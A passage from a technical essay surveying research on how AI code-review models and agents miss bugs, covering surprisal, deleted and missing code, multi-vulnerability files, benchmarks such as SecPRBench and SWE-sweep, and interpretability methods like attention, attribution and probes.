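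Surprisal can also be high for reasons unrelated to bugs. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) notes that the first tokens in a passage often score high because the model has little context for them, and that rare constants and formatting choices can too. A reviewer guided by raw surprisal might therefore spend too long at the top of a file.

Complex code also stands out, but its apparent link with defects may be largely due to its length. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that longer code had more defects in every language and for every human or AI author. Once length was adjusted for, structural measures generally correlated only weakly with total defects.

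These experiments test whether surprising code deserves more scrutiny, not whether AI reviewers give it more. A reviewer built on a language model does not have to follow the model's surprisal, because it can also reason about what the code is for.

### Bugs in ordinary-looking code

Surprisal works best for bugs that depart from a pattern in the surrounding code. In Netty, a Java networking library, a developer called `setSuccess` where `trySuccess` had been used three times in the same file. The faulty line had 5.96 bits of surprisal, and the corrected line had 1.34.

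Surprisal works badly for bugs written in familiar code. In another case that Ray and colleagues describe, a developer copied a statement containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied statement was already common in the project, so it was not surprising. The correction was new and raised the line's surprisal by 5.75 bits, so choosing the less surprising version would have kept the bug.

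The bugs in the earlier login and rating examples are of this kind, since `return sessions.get(token)` and `total / len(rows)` are both standard Python. To find either bug, a reviewer has to compare the line with something else, such as the code that calls it or a statement of what it should do.

Surprisal does not depend on how much harm a line of code can do. A misspelt name in a log message may have much higher surprisal than a standard-looking line that lets an attacker log in.

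### Deleted lines

Some defects consist of missing code, so there is no faulty line to find. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version of this problem by giving models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asking them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and diffs of GitHub pull requests. From the diffs, the researchers removed only added or deleted lines that appeared once.

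The table gives F1 scores. Pull requests were the hardest for most of the stronger models:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |

The 40.0% was the best result on pull requests in June 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so it does not measure what current reviewers can do.

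Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how attention works. When a transformer processes a token, it compares a "query" computed from that token with a "key" computed from each token it can draw on, and gives the best matches the largest weights. A deleted line has no tokens, and so no keys, in the edited copy. Detecting the deletion requires finding a line in the original that has no counterpart in the copy. When a search for a counterpart fails, the weights still add up to one and fall on other tokens, so the failure leaves no clear trace.

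To test this idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. On pull requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning improved from 35.7% to 64.9%, and GPT-4.1-mini from 31.3% to 46.8%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also makes the task easier for any reader by showing where the gaps are. Finding the gaps also can't be the whole difficulty, because Claude's score was still far from perfect when every gap was marked.

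Fu and colleagues also found that models were much better at spotting added lines, scoring at least 86.2% on pull requests. This comparison is of limited value because the added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and stand out sharply from code. A fairer test would add ordinary lines of code.

The results matter less for deleted code in a normal review, because the diff marks each deletion with a minus sign. The reviewer still has to judge whether the deletion is safe, but does not have to find it.

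### Checks that nobody wrote

A diff cannot mark a line that never existed. Suppose a pull request adds the second of these functions to a program that already contains the first:

```python
def delete_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    require_admin(user)
    db.delete("invoices", invoice_id)

def delete_customer(user, customer_id):
    db.delete("customers", customer_id)
```

The new function lets any user delete a customer. No earlier version had a permission check, so the reviewer has to infer that one is needed from other sources, such as the neighbouring function, the project's rules or general knowledge of how such programs work. The reviewer also has to know who is meant to be able to delete customers, because the function is correct if any user may do so.

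Recognising that code lacks something it needs is a different skill from finding deleted text, which is what AbsenceBench tests. A model could list every deleted line and still not realise that a function that deletes customers needs a permission check, or it could know that such functions usually start with a check but lose its place when comparing two long documents. Fu and colleagues say that their benchmark covers only deleted text, not the subtler omissions that matter in code review.

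Missing checks can be easy to notice when a strong convention calls for them. In Lucene, a search library, a developer created a directory without checking whether the operation had succeeded. Java programs usually test the result of that call, so the unchecked call scored 9.21 bits in Ray and colleagues' data, compared with 5.34 for the corrected line. The models in MCR-Bench also found missing or inadequate error checks more often than defects in general, though human reviewers had already noticed all of them. A missing check is probably harder to notice when only the rules of a particular business require it, because no general convention calls for it.

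### Several vulnerabilities in one file

Most benchmarks count one known bug per task, but real changes can contain several. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models find a smaller share of the bugs when a file contains more of them. The researchers took real source files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens and had a language model insert one, three, five or nine security vulnerabilities of different types. Five models had to list every vulnerability type present, choosing from 25 common ones.

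The table shows average recall across the five models, calculated from the published results.

| Vulnerabilities in the file | C | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 80% | 91% |
| 3 | 51% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 42% | 31% | 42% |
| 9 | 35% | 32% | 33% |

The models found about one vulnerability in files with a single vulnerability, about two in files with five and three in files with nine, so they kept finding more, but at a much lower rate. Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as "giving up" after finding a few problems, but if the models had stopped at a fixed number, the number found would have levelled off.

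In Python, by contrast, average recall fell from 51% with one vulnerability to 36% with three, then recovered to 51% with nine. This average excludes Mistral, whose published Python results are identical to its C results, presumably by mistake. A general tendency to give up would not explain the recovery.

The experiment also has a more basic weakness, which is that the researchers describe no check that the inserting model had added every vulnerability it was asked for. If the model added only five of nine, a perfect reviewer would score 56%. The model may also have inserted the most suitable types of vulnerability first, so that files with nine vulnerabilities contained more subtle or artificial ones. Precision was close to 100% almost everywhere, which is surprising for real files of this length and may mean that the inserted code was unusually easy to classify. The models are also fairly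 old and include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3.

*Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall for data-analysis programs. GPT-4o identified the line that caused the error in 39.0% of programs with one bug and 20.3% of programs with several. These figures do not seem comparable with recall, because the second appears to require the model to get the whole set of bugs right. The programs with several bugs had 2.87 on average, so a model that found each bug independently 39% of the time would find all of them only about 7% of the time. If the second figure does require the whole set, GPT-4o did better than that, and the fall is not evidence that one bug distracts the model from another.

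Reasoning models' scores fell less in a smaller comparison from the same study. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 43.8% to 35.0%, while GPT-4o fell from 35.4% to 12.5%. The comparison included only 40 programs with several bugs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Whether models stop looking or stop reporting

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" when finding one abnormality on a scan makes the reader more likely to miss another. To show the same effect in code review, an experiment must show that reviewers miss a bug they would have found if another bug had not been there. Finding a smaller share of nine bugs than of one does not show this, because the additional bugs may be harder to find. The earlier experiment on human code reviewers came closer, and it found that they were not significantly worse at finding other types of bug when a comment had already pointed one out.

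"Stop looking" also means different things for different AI reviewers. The models that Pushkar and colleagues tested received the whole file at once and had to reply with only a list. Such a model processes the entire file before it writes the first item, so it can't leave any of it unread. It can still fail to recognise a vulnerability, or recognise one but end the list before including it. An agent that opens files one at a time, however, may find one serious bug and write its review without opening the rest.

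In other experiments, models missed at least some bugs because of how they were asked to report them. Models reviewing Go code gained more from added context when they could list every issue than when they had to choose one, and two models in CRBugBench found more bugs when the prompt asked them to be comprehensive. Neither result shows what happens after a model has found its first bug.

A direct test of whether an obvious bug keeps a model from finding a subtle one would use a file containing both and a second copy with only the obvious bug fixed. If the model finds the subtle bug more often in the second copy over many runs, the obvious bug was interfering. For runs where the model missed the subtle bug, the experimenter could then ask it whether the relevant function contains a bug, and ask the same about sound functions to catch a model that always answers yes. A correct answer would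 show that the model could recognise the bug, although the question itself might have prompted a closer look. An agent's trajectory would also show whether it opened the function before stopping.

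## What review agents open, and why they still miss

Together with the final report, an agent's trajectory (the record of its steps) can show how far the agent got before it missed a bug. In the earlier login example, where a change to `sessions.py` broke an unchanged function in `admin.py`, an agent could miss the bug in any of these ways:

- It never opens `admin.py`.
- It opens `admin.py` but reports nothing about it.
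- It criticises the right code for the wrong reason, for example because returning `None` makes failed logins harder to trace.
- It suspects that `is_logged_in` relies on the old error, but drops the idea before writing its report.

Directing a review agent to more files can help when it never opened the relevant code, but does little when it read the right function and misunderstood it.

### How SecPRBench grades a review

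SecPRBench (October 2026) classifies misses in the most detail. It is a benchmark of security bugs by Yang and colleagues, a different team from CRBugBench's. It contains 265 changes that introduced a vulnerability into one of nine open-source projects, including the Firefox browser, the SQLite database and the encryption library OpenSSL. The agent gets the diff, the commit message and a copy of the code, but no project history or web access.

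Earlier benchmarks of security review mostly created vulnerable changes by undoing all or part of a later fix, which centres the diff on the faulty code. SecPRBench uses developers' original changes, including any unrelated edits.

A finding earns credit only if it explains the root cause: what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition the code violates. Pointing to the right line is not enough. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, first writes three to six criteria that distinguish the flaw from similar ones, then checks the agent's findings against them. Opus 5.5 is also one of the models under test, but there is little sign that it favoured itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same reports, the verdicts on Opus's own work differed in only seven tasks, and these nearly cancelled out. (Sonnet is also an Anthropic model, so this is not a fully independent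 check.)

### Misses by stage

The table shows each model's recall and, in the last four columns, a percentage breakdown of its misses. A "flawed file" is any file that the researchers considered necessary to explain the flaw.

| Model | Recall | Misses | Never opened a flawed file | Opened one, reported nothing | Reported only on other files | Reported on a flawed file, wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
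| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 58 | 0.0% | 8.6% | 12.1% | 79.3% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 63 | 0.0% | 22.2% | 15.9% | 61.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 67 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 69 | 5.8% | 7.2% | 2.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 108 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 11.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 117 | 0.0% | 35.0% | 11.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 118 | 0.0% | 35.6% | 8.5% | 55.9% |
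| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 179 | 1.1% | 29.1% | 8.4% | 61.5% |
| All eight | 63.3% | 779 | 1.5% | 21.6% | 9.4% | 67.5% |

Yang and colleagues found that in 68% of misses, the agent reported on a file that held the flaw but argued for a different mechanism. They conclude that most misses are misdiagnoses, not oversights. On CRBugBench, where agents spent three-quarters of their turns reading and searching, the best model, Claude Opus 5, showed a similar pattern. It commented on the faulty file in 91.9% of runs and identified the bug in 75%, so it had commented on the right file in about two-thirds of its misses.

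All eight agents typically wrote more output on the tasks they missed than on those they got right, so giving up early does not alone explain the misses. Larger diffs account for part of the extra output, and Opus 5.5's output did not clearly differ between hits and misses of similar difficulty.

However, the 68% figure doesn't show that the agents nearly found the flaw. An agent can easily comment on a flawed file by chance, since the median change touches only four files and most of the agents filed two or three findings per review. The agents also reviewed a repaired version of every change. When they reported any findings on the repaired code, 92.3% of those reports still commented on a file that had contained the flaw. Scoring by location alone would credit the agents with finding the flaw in 75% of their reviews of repaired code.

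About half of the reports in the 68%, or roughly a third of all misses, also name a function involved in the flaw. The true share may be higher because some functions were renamed before the fix. The last column of the table therefore mixes two failures. Some agents examined the flaw and explained it wrongly, while others criticised something else in the same file and may never have considered the flaw.

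The column for unopened files has the opposite problem, because it probably understates how often agents fail to open files. The diff almost always includes a flawed file, so an agent could hardly avoid seeing one. When a flaw involves several files, opening any one of them also counts, so an agent that opened `sessions.py` but not `admin.py` would not appear in this column.

The GPT models returned an empty report far more often than most of the others, but the models themselves may not be the cause. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, while the other five ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and were prompted to report every plausible failure and to keep reviewing after each finding.

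### The right place for the wrong reason

A nine-line change to curl, a file-transfer tool, shows how a misdiagnosis can happen. The change left a pointer to a file path stored in a network connection's buffer. Once curl frees the connection, the pointer refers to freed memory. This is a use-after-free bug, which attackers can sometimes exploit.

All eight agents commented on the file. Four reported a leak, meaning that the program never frees the buffer, and the three GPT agents called the line a logic bug. A leak is almost the reverse of a use-after-free, so a developer who believed the leak report would add code to free the buffer and leave the dangling pointer in place.

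A miss can be very close to a hit, though. GLM 5.3 reported that the path pointed into memory owned by the connection, but described this as a leak and a possible future hazard. Sonnet 4.6 would have counted that report as a hit, but Opus 5.5 counted it as a miss, and the researchers agreed with Opus. A developer who read GLM's report might still have found the bug. The researchers did not recheck all the reports in the 68%, so these may include other near misses.

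Some explanations would steer a developer away from the bug. *Beyond True or False* (2026) describes a report in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a C function vulnerable. The model blamed a call to `sprintf` and praised the use of `strncpy` as "good practice", but the `strncpy` call was the actual vulnerability.

A benchmark that records only whether the reviewer objected to the change misses such errors. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, 31 pull requests with known vulnerabilities. CodeRabbit raised a serious security objection to 24 of them but identified the vulnerability in only 16. In one case, a new feature let users of one project resume another project's saved session and read its contents. CodeRabbit objected to how the browser displayed secrets, and fixing that would have left the vulnerability in place.

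The gap was widest where the flaw was a missing check. CodeRabbit objected to 9 of these 14 changes and identified the missing check in 3. The sample is small, and it does not fairly represent what CodeRabbit would meet in practice because the researchers found 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities with their own competing tool.

### Flaws that involve several files

SecPRBench includes a bug with the same structure as the login example. Wasmtime runs programs written in WebAssembly, a format designed to keep untrusted code isolated. These programs store references in tables, and a program can define its own tables or import them from elsewhere. Wasmtime numbers tables in two ways. Suppose a program imports one table and defines two:

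| Table | Number among all tables | Number among the program's own tables |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 0 | none |
| First own table | 1 | 0 |
| Second own table | 2 | 1 |

A change to the Wasmtime function that fills a table made it expect a number that counts only the program's own tables. Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers, still passed a number that counts imported tables too, and the change did not touch that code. If the imported table was number 0, a request to fill it would fill the program's first own table instead.

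To find the bug, a reviewer has to open the unchanged caller, notice that the two pieces of code use different numbering, and work out that the function can reach the wrong table. A finding that explains this earns credit even without a working attack, but a general warning that the number might be out of bounds earns none, even if it concerns the right call. An agent could write that warning without opening the caller, and SecPRBench would still classify the miss as a wrong mechanism rather than an unopened file.

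This may help explain why recall falls when flaws span more files. Across the eight models, recall was 69.6% for flaws in one file and 38.5% for flaws in five or more. Larger diffs don't fully explain the drop. Among changes that touched two to five files, recall was 76.5% when one file was flawed and 55.1% when two or more were. Among larger changes, it was 59.0% with one flawed file and 38.6% with at least five. Flaws that span many files may also be harder in other ways, and the benchmark did not test whether opening the remaining files would have helped.

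Chen and colleagues found that CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 vulnerabilities that a reviewer could confirm from the files in the pull request, but none of the seven that required evidence from other files.

They also let an agent, OpenAI's Codex, search the whole repository. They ran it twice on each of three pull requests where the evidence was in code with a similar role but no direct link to the change. (The earlier `delete_invoice` function has this relationship to `delete_customer`, and its permission check shows what the new function lacks.) Codex objected to the change in four of the six runs but never identified the vulnerability. Three pull requests are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent with access to every file can still fail to find the relevant one or to recognize why it matters.

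### Suspicions that never reach the report

SecPRBench has no category for agents that suspected the right flaw and then dropped it, so its results don't distinguish them from agents that noticed nothing or agents that preferred another explanation.

*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes two forms of this failure in agents that searched the Linux kernel. In one, the agent rejected or stopped investigating a possible vulnerability before settling the question that would have confirmed it or ruled it out. In the other, the agent found evidence of a vulnerability, but its final report omitted the finding or essential details such as the mechanism. The second form may account for some of the bugs that two CRBugBench models reported only when the prompt asked them to be comprehensive.

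Two security harnesses in SecPRBench show how much the reporting policy can matter. GPT-5.6 sol's recall was 8.3 percentage points lower in OpenAI's Codex Security than in the ordinary Codex harness, at about five times the cost. The model found 31 flaws only in the ordinary harness, and for 21 of them Codex Security reported no findings at all. In some of these cases it may have identified the right flaw as a possibility and then rejected it, or it may have examined less of the code, since its rules limit the review to the diff and the code directly supporting it.

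On the 260 tasks it completed, Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5%, at about ten times the typical cost. The average report grew from 2.5 findings to 8.4, but the first finding did not get noticeably better. With or without the harness, it identified the flaw at most 54.6% of the time, so a developer who read only the top of the report would probably gain little.

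The extra findings included some flaws that were hard to catch. The eight models in their ordinary harnesses all missed the same 23 flaws. Defending Code completed 22 of the 23 tasks containing them and found six of the flaws, each in a report of 14 to 32 findings. SecPRBench does not measure how many of the extra findings were correct.

At least four models reported findings for nearly all of the 23 flaws that every model missed. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by every model would be less than one. Thirteen of the 23 are logic errors, which the models found 51.5% of the time on average, compared with 73.1% for memory errors such as use-after-free. Recognising a logic error often requires knowing what the program should do. Bug types are unevenly spread across projects, but the gap in detection rates remained after the researchers excluded V8,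 the JavaScript engine with the lowest recall.

### Searching without a diff

A diff puts the agent close to the bug from the start. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed that help. It gave agents 100 repositories containing 4,068 known bugs and asked them to find and fix as many as possible, with no hint about what or where the bugs were. Each repository was set to a past version that contained many bugs developers later fixed. The study kept only bugs that a reader could recognise from the repository itself, for example because the documentation described different behaviour. An agent gets credit for a fix if it passes hidden tests for that bug and breaks none of the project's existing tests.

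The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs. The table shows how far four models got on a slightly larger set of bugs. A "relevant file" is one the developers changed to fix the bug.

| Model | Share of repository's files read (median) | Bugs with a relevant file read | Bugs with a relevant file edited | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.9% | 38.5% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.4% | 37.9% | 17.1% | 2.7% |
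| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.6% | 23.4% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 36.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |

The agents read most of a small repository but only a few per cent of a large one. Every run ended because the agent submitted its work, before reaching the limit of 1,000 steps or 12 hours. The longest run took 648 steps.

The files the agents opened made up a few per cent of a typical repository but were relevant to over a third of the bugs, so their choices were far from random. The agents may have recognised risky code, or they may have opened large, central files, which are the most conspicuous and are involved in more bugs.

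Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read a relevant file for nearly the same share of bugs, but Sol edited a relevant file more than three times as often. According to a separate count by language models, Sol attempted about 4,000 fixes across the benchmark and Opus about 390. Opus may have recognised fewer bugs, or it may have been more reluctant to change code it suspected. The prompt warned that breaking any existing test would reduce the score to zero, which would discourage a cautious agent. Many of the fixes that earned no credit may have repaired real bugs outside the benchmark.

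### Knowing where the bug is and knowing what is wrong

The gap between reading a file and fixing its bug could come from poor diagnosis or from poor repairs. Lieret and colleagues separated these by giving agents hints on 20 of the repositories, which contained 684 bugs. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the agent was given | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Names of the files to fix | 11.0% |
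| Exact lines to fix | 19.2% |
| Exact lines, one bug per run | 39.2% |
| Users' descriptions of the bugs | 75.3% |
| Descriptions and exact lines, one bug per run | 87.3% |

Location clearly matters, because giving Sol the exact lines and a separate run for each bug raised the result about eightfold, though part of that gain came from working on one bug at a time. Even then, Sol failed to fix 61% of the bugs. Adding a description of what was going wrong reduced the failures to 13%. So for nearly half of the bugs, Sol could write a working repair once someone described the problem, but not when it knew only which lines to change.

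This makes "attention" a misleading word for much of what goes wrong. An agent that is given the exact lines and a whole run to study them still often fails, even though it has the right code in view. Many misdiagnoses are failures of attention if the word also covers working out how the code behaves under the conditions that trigger the bug, but telling the agent where to look would not fix them.

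In some tasks, the main obstacle comes before diagnosis. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) had agents look for bugs by using running software, and a model judged how far each agent got. Agents identified the feature with the bug in 75.4% of runs, identified the faulty behaviour in 50.0%, and passed the final stage, which tests the repair, in 40.8%. The largest drop was between identifying the feature and identifying the faulty behaviour, because agents often reached the feature but never performed the action that exposed the bug. In one task, Grok 4.6 accepted and withdrew answers on a question-and-answer site but never opened a question through its short link, where the fault was. Review agents that seldom run code could miss bugs in the same way, by never considering the input that causes the failure.

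### What opening a file leaves unknown

All these studies count a file as read once the agent opens it, even if the agent displays only fifty of its several thousand lines. Lieret and colleagues therefore also counted lines. After 140 actions, Opus 5 had read an average of 35.8% of the relevant files in a repository and 23.8% of the lines in those files. GPT-5.6 Sol had read more of the files (39.9%) but only 9.0% of the lines. The line figures are too low, especially for Sol, because the logs contained exact line numbers for only 56% of Sol's requests to read a file and 78% of Opus's.

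Even a complete record of lines would show only what entered the model's context. Two agents' trajectories could list the same lines even if one agent studied a faulty line and judged it correct, as Opus 5 did in the Elasticsearch case, and the other displayed the line but never assessed it.

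## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can study more than an agent's trajectory. They can record the numbers the model computes while reading, or change them and see what happens. Outsiders can't do this with the closed models behind most commercial reviewers, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them fairly small.

### Attention weights

Attention weights determine how much each token draws on itself and the tokens before it. A transformer computes a separate set of weights in each attention head, and every layer has several heads. Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers of eight heads, so reading a 1,000-token function produces about 100 million weights. To turn these into one score per line of code, a researcher has to decide which heads to include and how to combine their weights.

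These scores can be badly misleading about where bugs are. *Where's the Bug?* (Stein, Wayne and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that trains a model to tell buggy code from sound code, then takes the line with the most attention in the last layer as the bug's location. With an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the method nearly always picked the first line and was right 6.7% of the time on average across eight datasets, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. A likely reason is that many language models put a large share of their attention on the start of a text, whatever it contains. The method was right 22.6% of the time with CodeBERT, an older model whose tokens can also draw on later text.

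*Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) compared the attention weights of three language models with where 25 developers looked while answering the same questions about short programs, such as whether two threads could block each other forever. The best match was a correlation of 0.23, for CodeGen, so its weights accounted for about 5% of the variation in the developers' gaze. When the researchers used the weights to predict which line a developer would look at next, they were right 47% of the time, compared with 42.3% for a prediction based on other developers' sessions.

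Later work uses gaze to train models. *EYEMULATOR* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 27 programmers reading and writing Java to estimate which kinds of token they looked at most, then gave those tokens more weight in training. Six small models improved at completing, translating and summarising code in all 36 combinations of model, task and amount of training data. However, the researchers reported a selected run for each combination, which makes the consistency less impressive. Their formula also gave extra weight to rare constructs, so some of the gain may be unrelated to gaze.

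None of these tasks was code review. Even a close match between a model's attention and human gaze would not show that the model checks the right code, because how long people look at code is a poor guide to where the bugs are.

### Whether attention weights explain an output

Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights are not a reliable explanation of what a model does. They found that the weights often differed from other measures of which words mattered, and that they could construct very different weights that left the prediction unchanged. Suppose a model flags a function as faulty while putting most of its attention weight on an `except` clause. If it still flags the function after someone moves that weight to a `return` statement, the weight on the `except` clause doesn't explain the prediction.

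Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative attention weights separately for each input. As Paltenghi and colleagues summarise the reply, a model with consistently misleading weights is very unlikely to arise.

The reply supports using attention weights as a source of hypotheses, but it doesn't show that a heavily weighted line affected the verdict. The original dispute also concerned recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. To find out whether a line mattered, a researcher has to change something and see whether the verdict changes.

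### Attribution, and replacing a piece of code

Attribution starts from the output and works backwards. The researcher picks a number to explain, such as how strongly the model favours the answer "vulnerable" over "safe", and calculates how much it would change if each token's internal representation changed slightly. A common version multiplies this slope by the representation itself:

$$c_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

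Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, $y$ is the output, and $c_i$ is the token's estimated contribution. A large $c_i$ means the verdict is sensitive to that token.

The estimate can fail because it measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a function lacks two safety checks and the model would flag it for either omission alone. Slightly changing the code around one omission hardly affects the verdict, because the other is enough to produce it. Both places can therefore get low scores, although together they account for the whole verdict.

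Replacing a piece of code and rerunning the model measures the effect of a real change. Deleting code can mislead because it may introduce a new bug, for example by removing the line that defines a variable. Replacing faulty code with its repaired version avoids this problem.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* had 68 models judge vulnerable C and C++ functions and, separately, the same functions after developers had fixed them. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 gave both versions the same verdict in 80% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 87%. Opus was right about both versions in 18% of pairs. For 37 of the 68 models, the results were consistent with no ability to tell the versions apart.

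The verdicts therefore depended mostly on the code that the two versions shared. Giving both versions the same verdict is sometimes reasonable, because a function may be vulnerable only when other code calls it in a certain way, and the models saw only the function. A fixed function may also contain another flaw. An unchanged verdict doesn't show whether the model missed the repair or detected it and gave the same answer.

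### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property of the code from the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ using code already known to be faulty or sound, without changing the model. They also have to choose a layer and a token. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices for the token: the last one, which can draw on everything before it, or an average over many tokens.

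If the probe works on new code, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the property, but that information may be something trivial, such as length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) shows how to check. Before a model had written any code, a probe predicted whether it would solve a programming task, with an AUC of 0.881. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Prompt length alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explained only a little of its success.

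### Probes compared with the model's own answers

Several studies have compared a probe with what the same model says about the code when asked.

| Study | Models | Measure | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* | Three, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Functions labelled correctly | 69–82% | 40–51% |
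| Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* | Five, 7 to 33 billion | Vulnerable version ranked above its fix | 61–67% | 45–58% |
| *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* | Six, 1.7 to 14 billion | Vulnerable version ranked above its fix | 81–82% | 50–57% |
| Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA* | Three, about 27 billion and larger | Functions labelled correctly | 59–60% | About 50–53% |

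The probe outperforms the model every time, which suggests that models contain information about flaws they don't report, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe learns from labelled examples, sometimes thousands, while the model gets a question and at most a few examples. The probe can therefore learn which kinds of code are labelled vulnerable in a particular dataset.

The results also depend on how answers are scored. Yu and colleagues counted unusable answers as wrong, and these made up about a quarter of their largest model's answers. In Wiryadi's experiment, the models gave the same written verdict for both versions of a function in 72% to 97% of cases. The table instead uses the probability each model assigned to "yes" after reasoning in writing, which can differ between versions even when the written verdict is the same. On this measure, the probe's lead was statistically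 significant for only one of the five models.

Reasoning can narrow the gap further. Lbath and Amini compared their probe with VulTriage, which calls a model three times to analyse a function. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the largest of their models, the probe scored 60.0% and VulTriage 59.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. With the other two models, the probe led by more than five points. So the output of at least one larger model could convey about as much as the probe could read from inside it. With that model, the probe's main advantage was speed, at about one second per function compared with six minutes for VulTriage.

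### What the probes may be reading

A fix usually adds code, often a check, so a probe can score well by detecting the added code. In the third study in the table, the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, and always labeling the shorter version vulnerable would have beaten every probe. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the median probe still ranked 78% correctly, while a classifier that only counted words and symbols ranked 64% correctly. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond length and vocabulary. But where the fix removed code, the median probe was right only 55% of the time, close to chance.

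Missing checks may also be easier to detect from a model's hidden states than other flaws. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tried to predict whether a model would write insecure code from its hidden states as it processed the prompt. The average AUC was 0.753 for flaws such as unchecked input and 0.674 for flaws that came from a single bad choice, such as a weak algorithm. The models were writing code, not reviewing it, so the result is only suggestive about reviewers.

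Probes also seem much better at comparing two versions of a function than at judging one alone. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction as the difference between the average hidden states of vulnerable C functions and of their fixed versions. In 87% to 88% of new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its fix. But a probe labeling single functions had an AUC of only about 0.65.

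Both results can be true. Suppose one vulnerable function scores 5.1 and its fix 5.0, while another scores 2.1 and its fix 2.0. The vulnerable function scores higher in each pair, but no single cut-off separates the vulnerable functions from the fixed ones.

Melo and colleagues suggest using this in code review, where every change has a before and an after version. They have not tested this, and they note that their direction may partly reflect code changes in general. All their pairs came from security fixes, so the more vulnerable version was always the older one. If the direction actually measured age, it would rate every change as an improvement, including the harmful changes a reviewer needs to catch. Testing it on ordinary changes that neither add nor remove a flaw would reveal this problem.

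Nobody appears to have published a probe study of whole pull requests, or of agents that open files as they go. The largest models in these studies are also much weaker than the strongest commercial ones. Lbath and Amini found that removing all the surrounding context lowered their probe's score by only 1.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant, so their result is weak evidence about bugs that span several files.

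### Why a successful probe doesn't show what the model uses

If a probe detects a defect that the review left out, the model's hidden states contained some sign of the defect, and the model failed somewhere between reading the code and writing the review. The sign may be vague. A probe that reacts to a missing check produces only a score, which would earn no credit under SecPRBench because a finding must explain the mechanism.

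The model may also never have used the information. Hidden states contain many things that have no bearing on the answer, such as the function's length. A probe for length would probably succeed, but that would not show that the model used length when judging security. To show that the model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the hidden states along it and see whether the answer changes as expected.

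Yu and colleagues did something close to this with models that write code. Pushing the hidden states towards "secure" raised the share of secure programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model from 76.8% to as much as 85.7%. Pushing the other way did not make the code clearly less secure, as it should have if the direction controlled security. The share stayed between 75.5% and 80.4%, depending on the method. When pushing towards insecure code, the researchers applied the corrections for different flaws all at once, and they suggest that these may have partly cancelled out. The experiment shows that changing the hidden states can affect the code a model writes, but not that a reviewing model bases its verdict on the same information.

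### Circuit tracing in a small model

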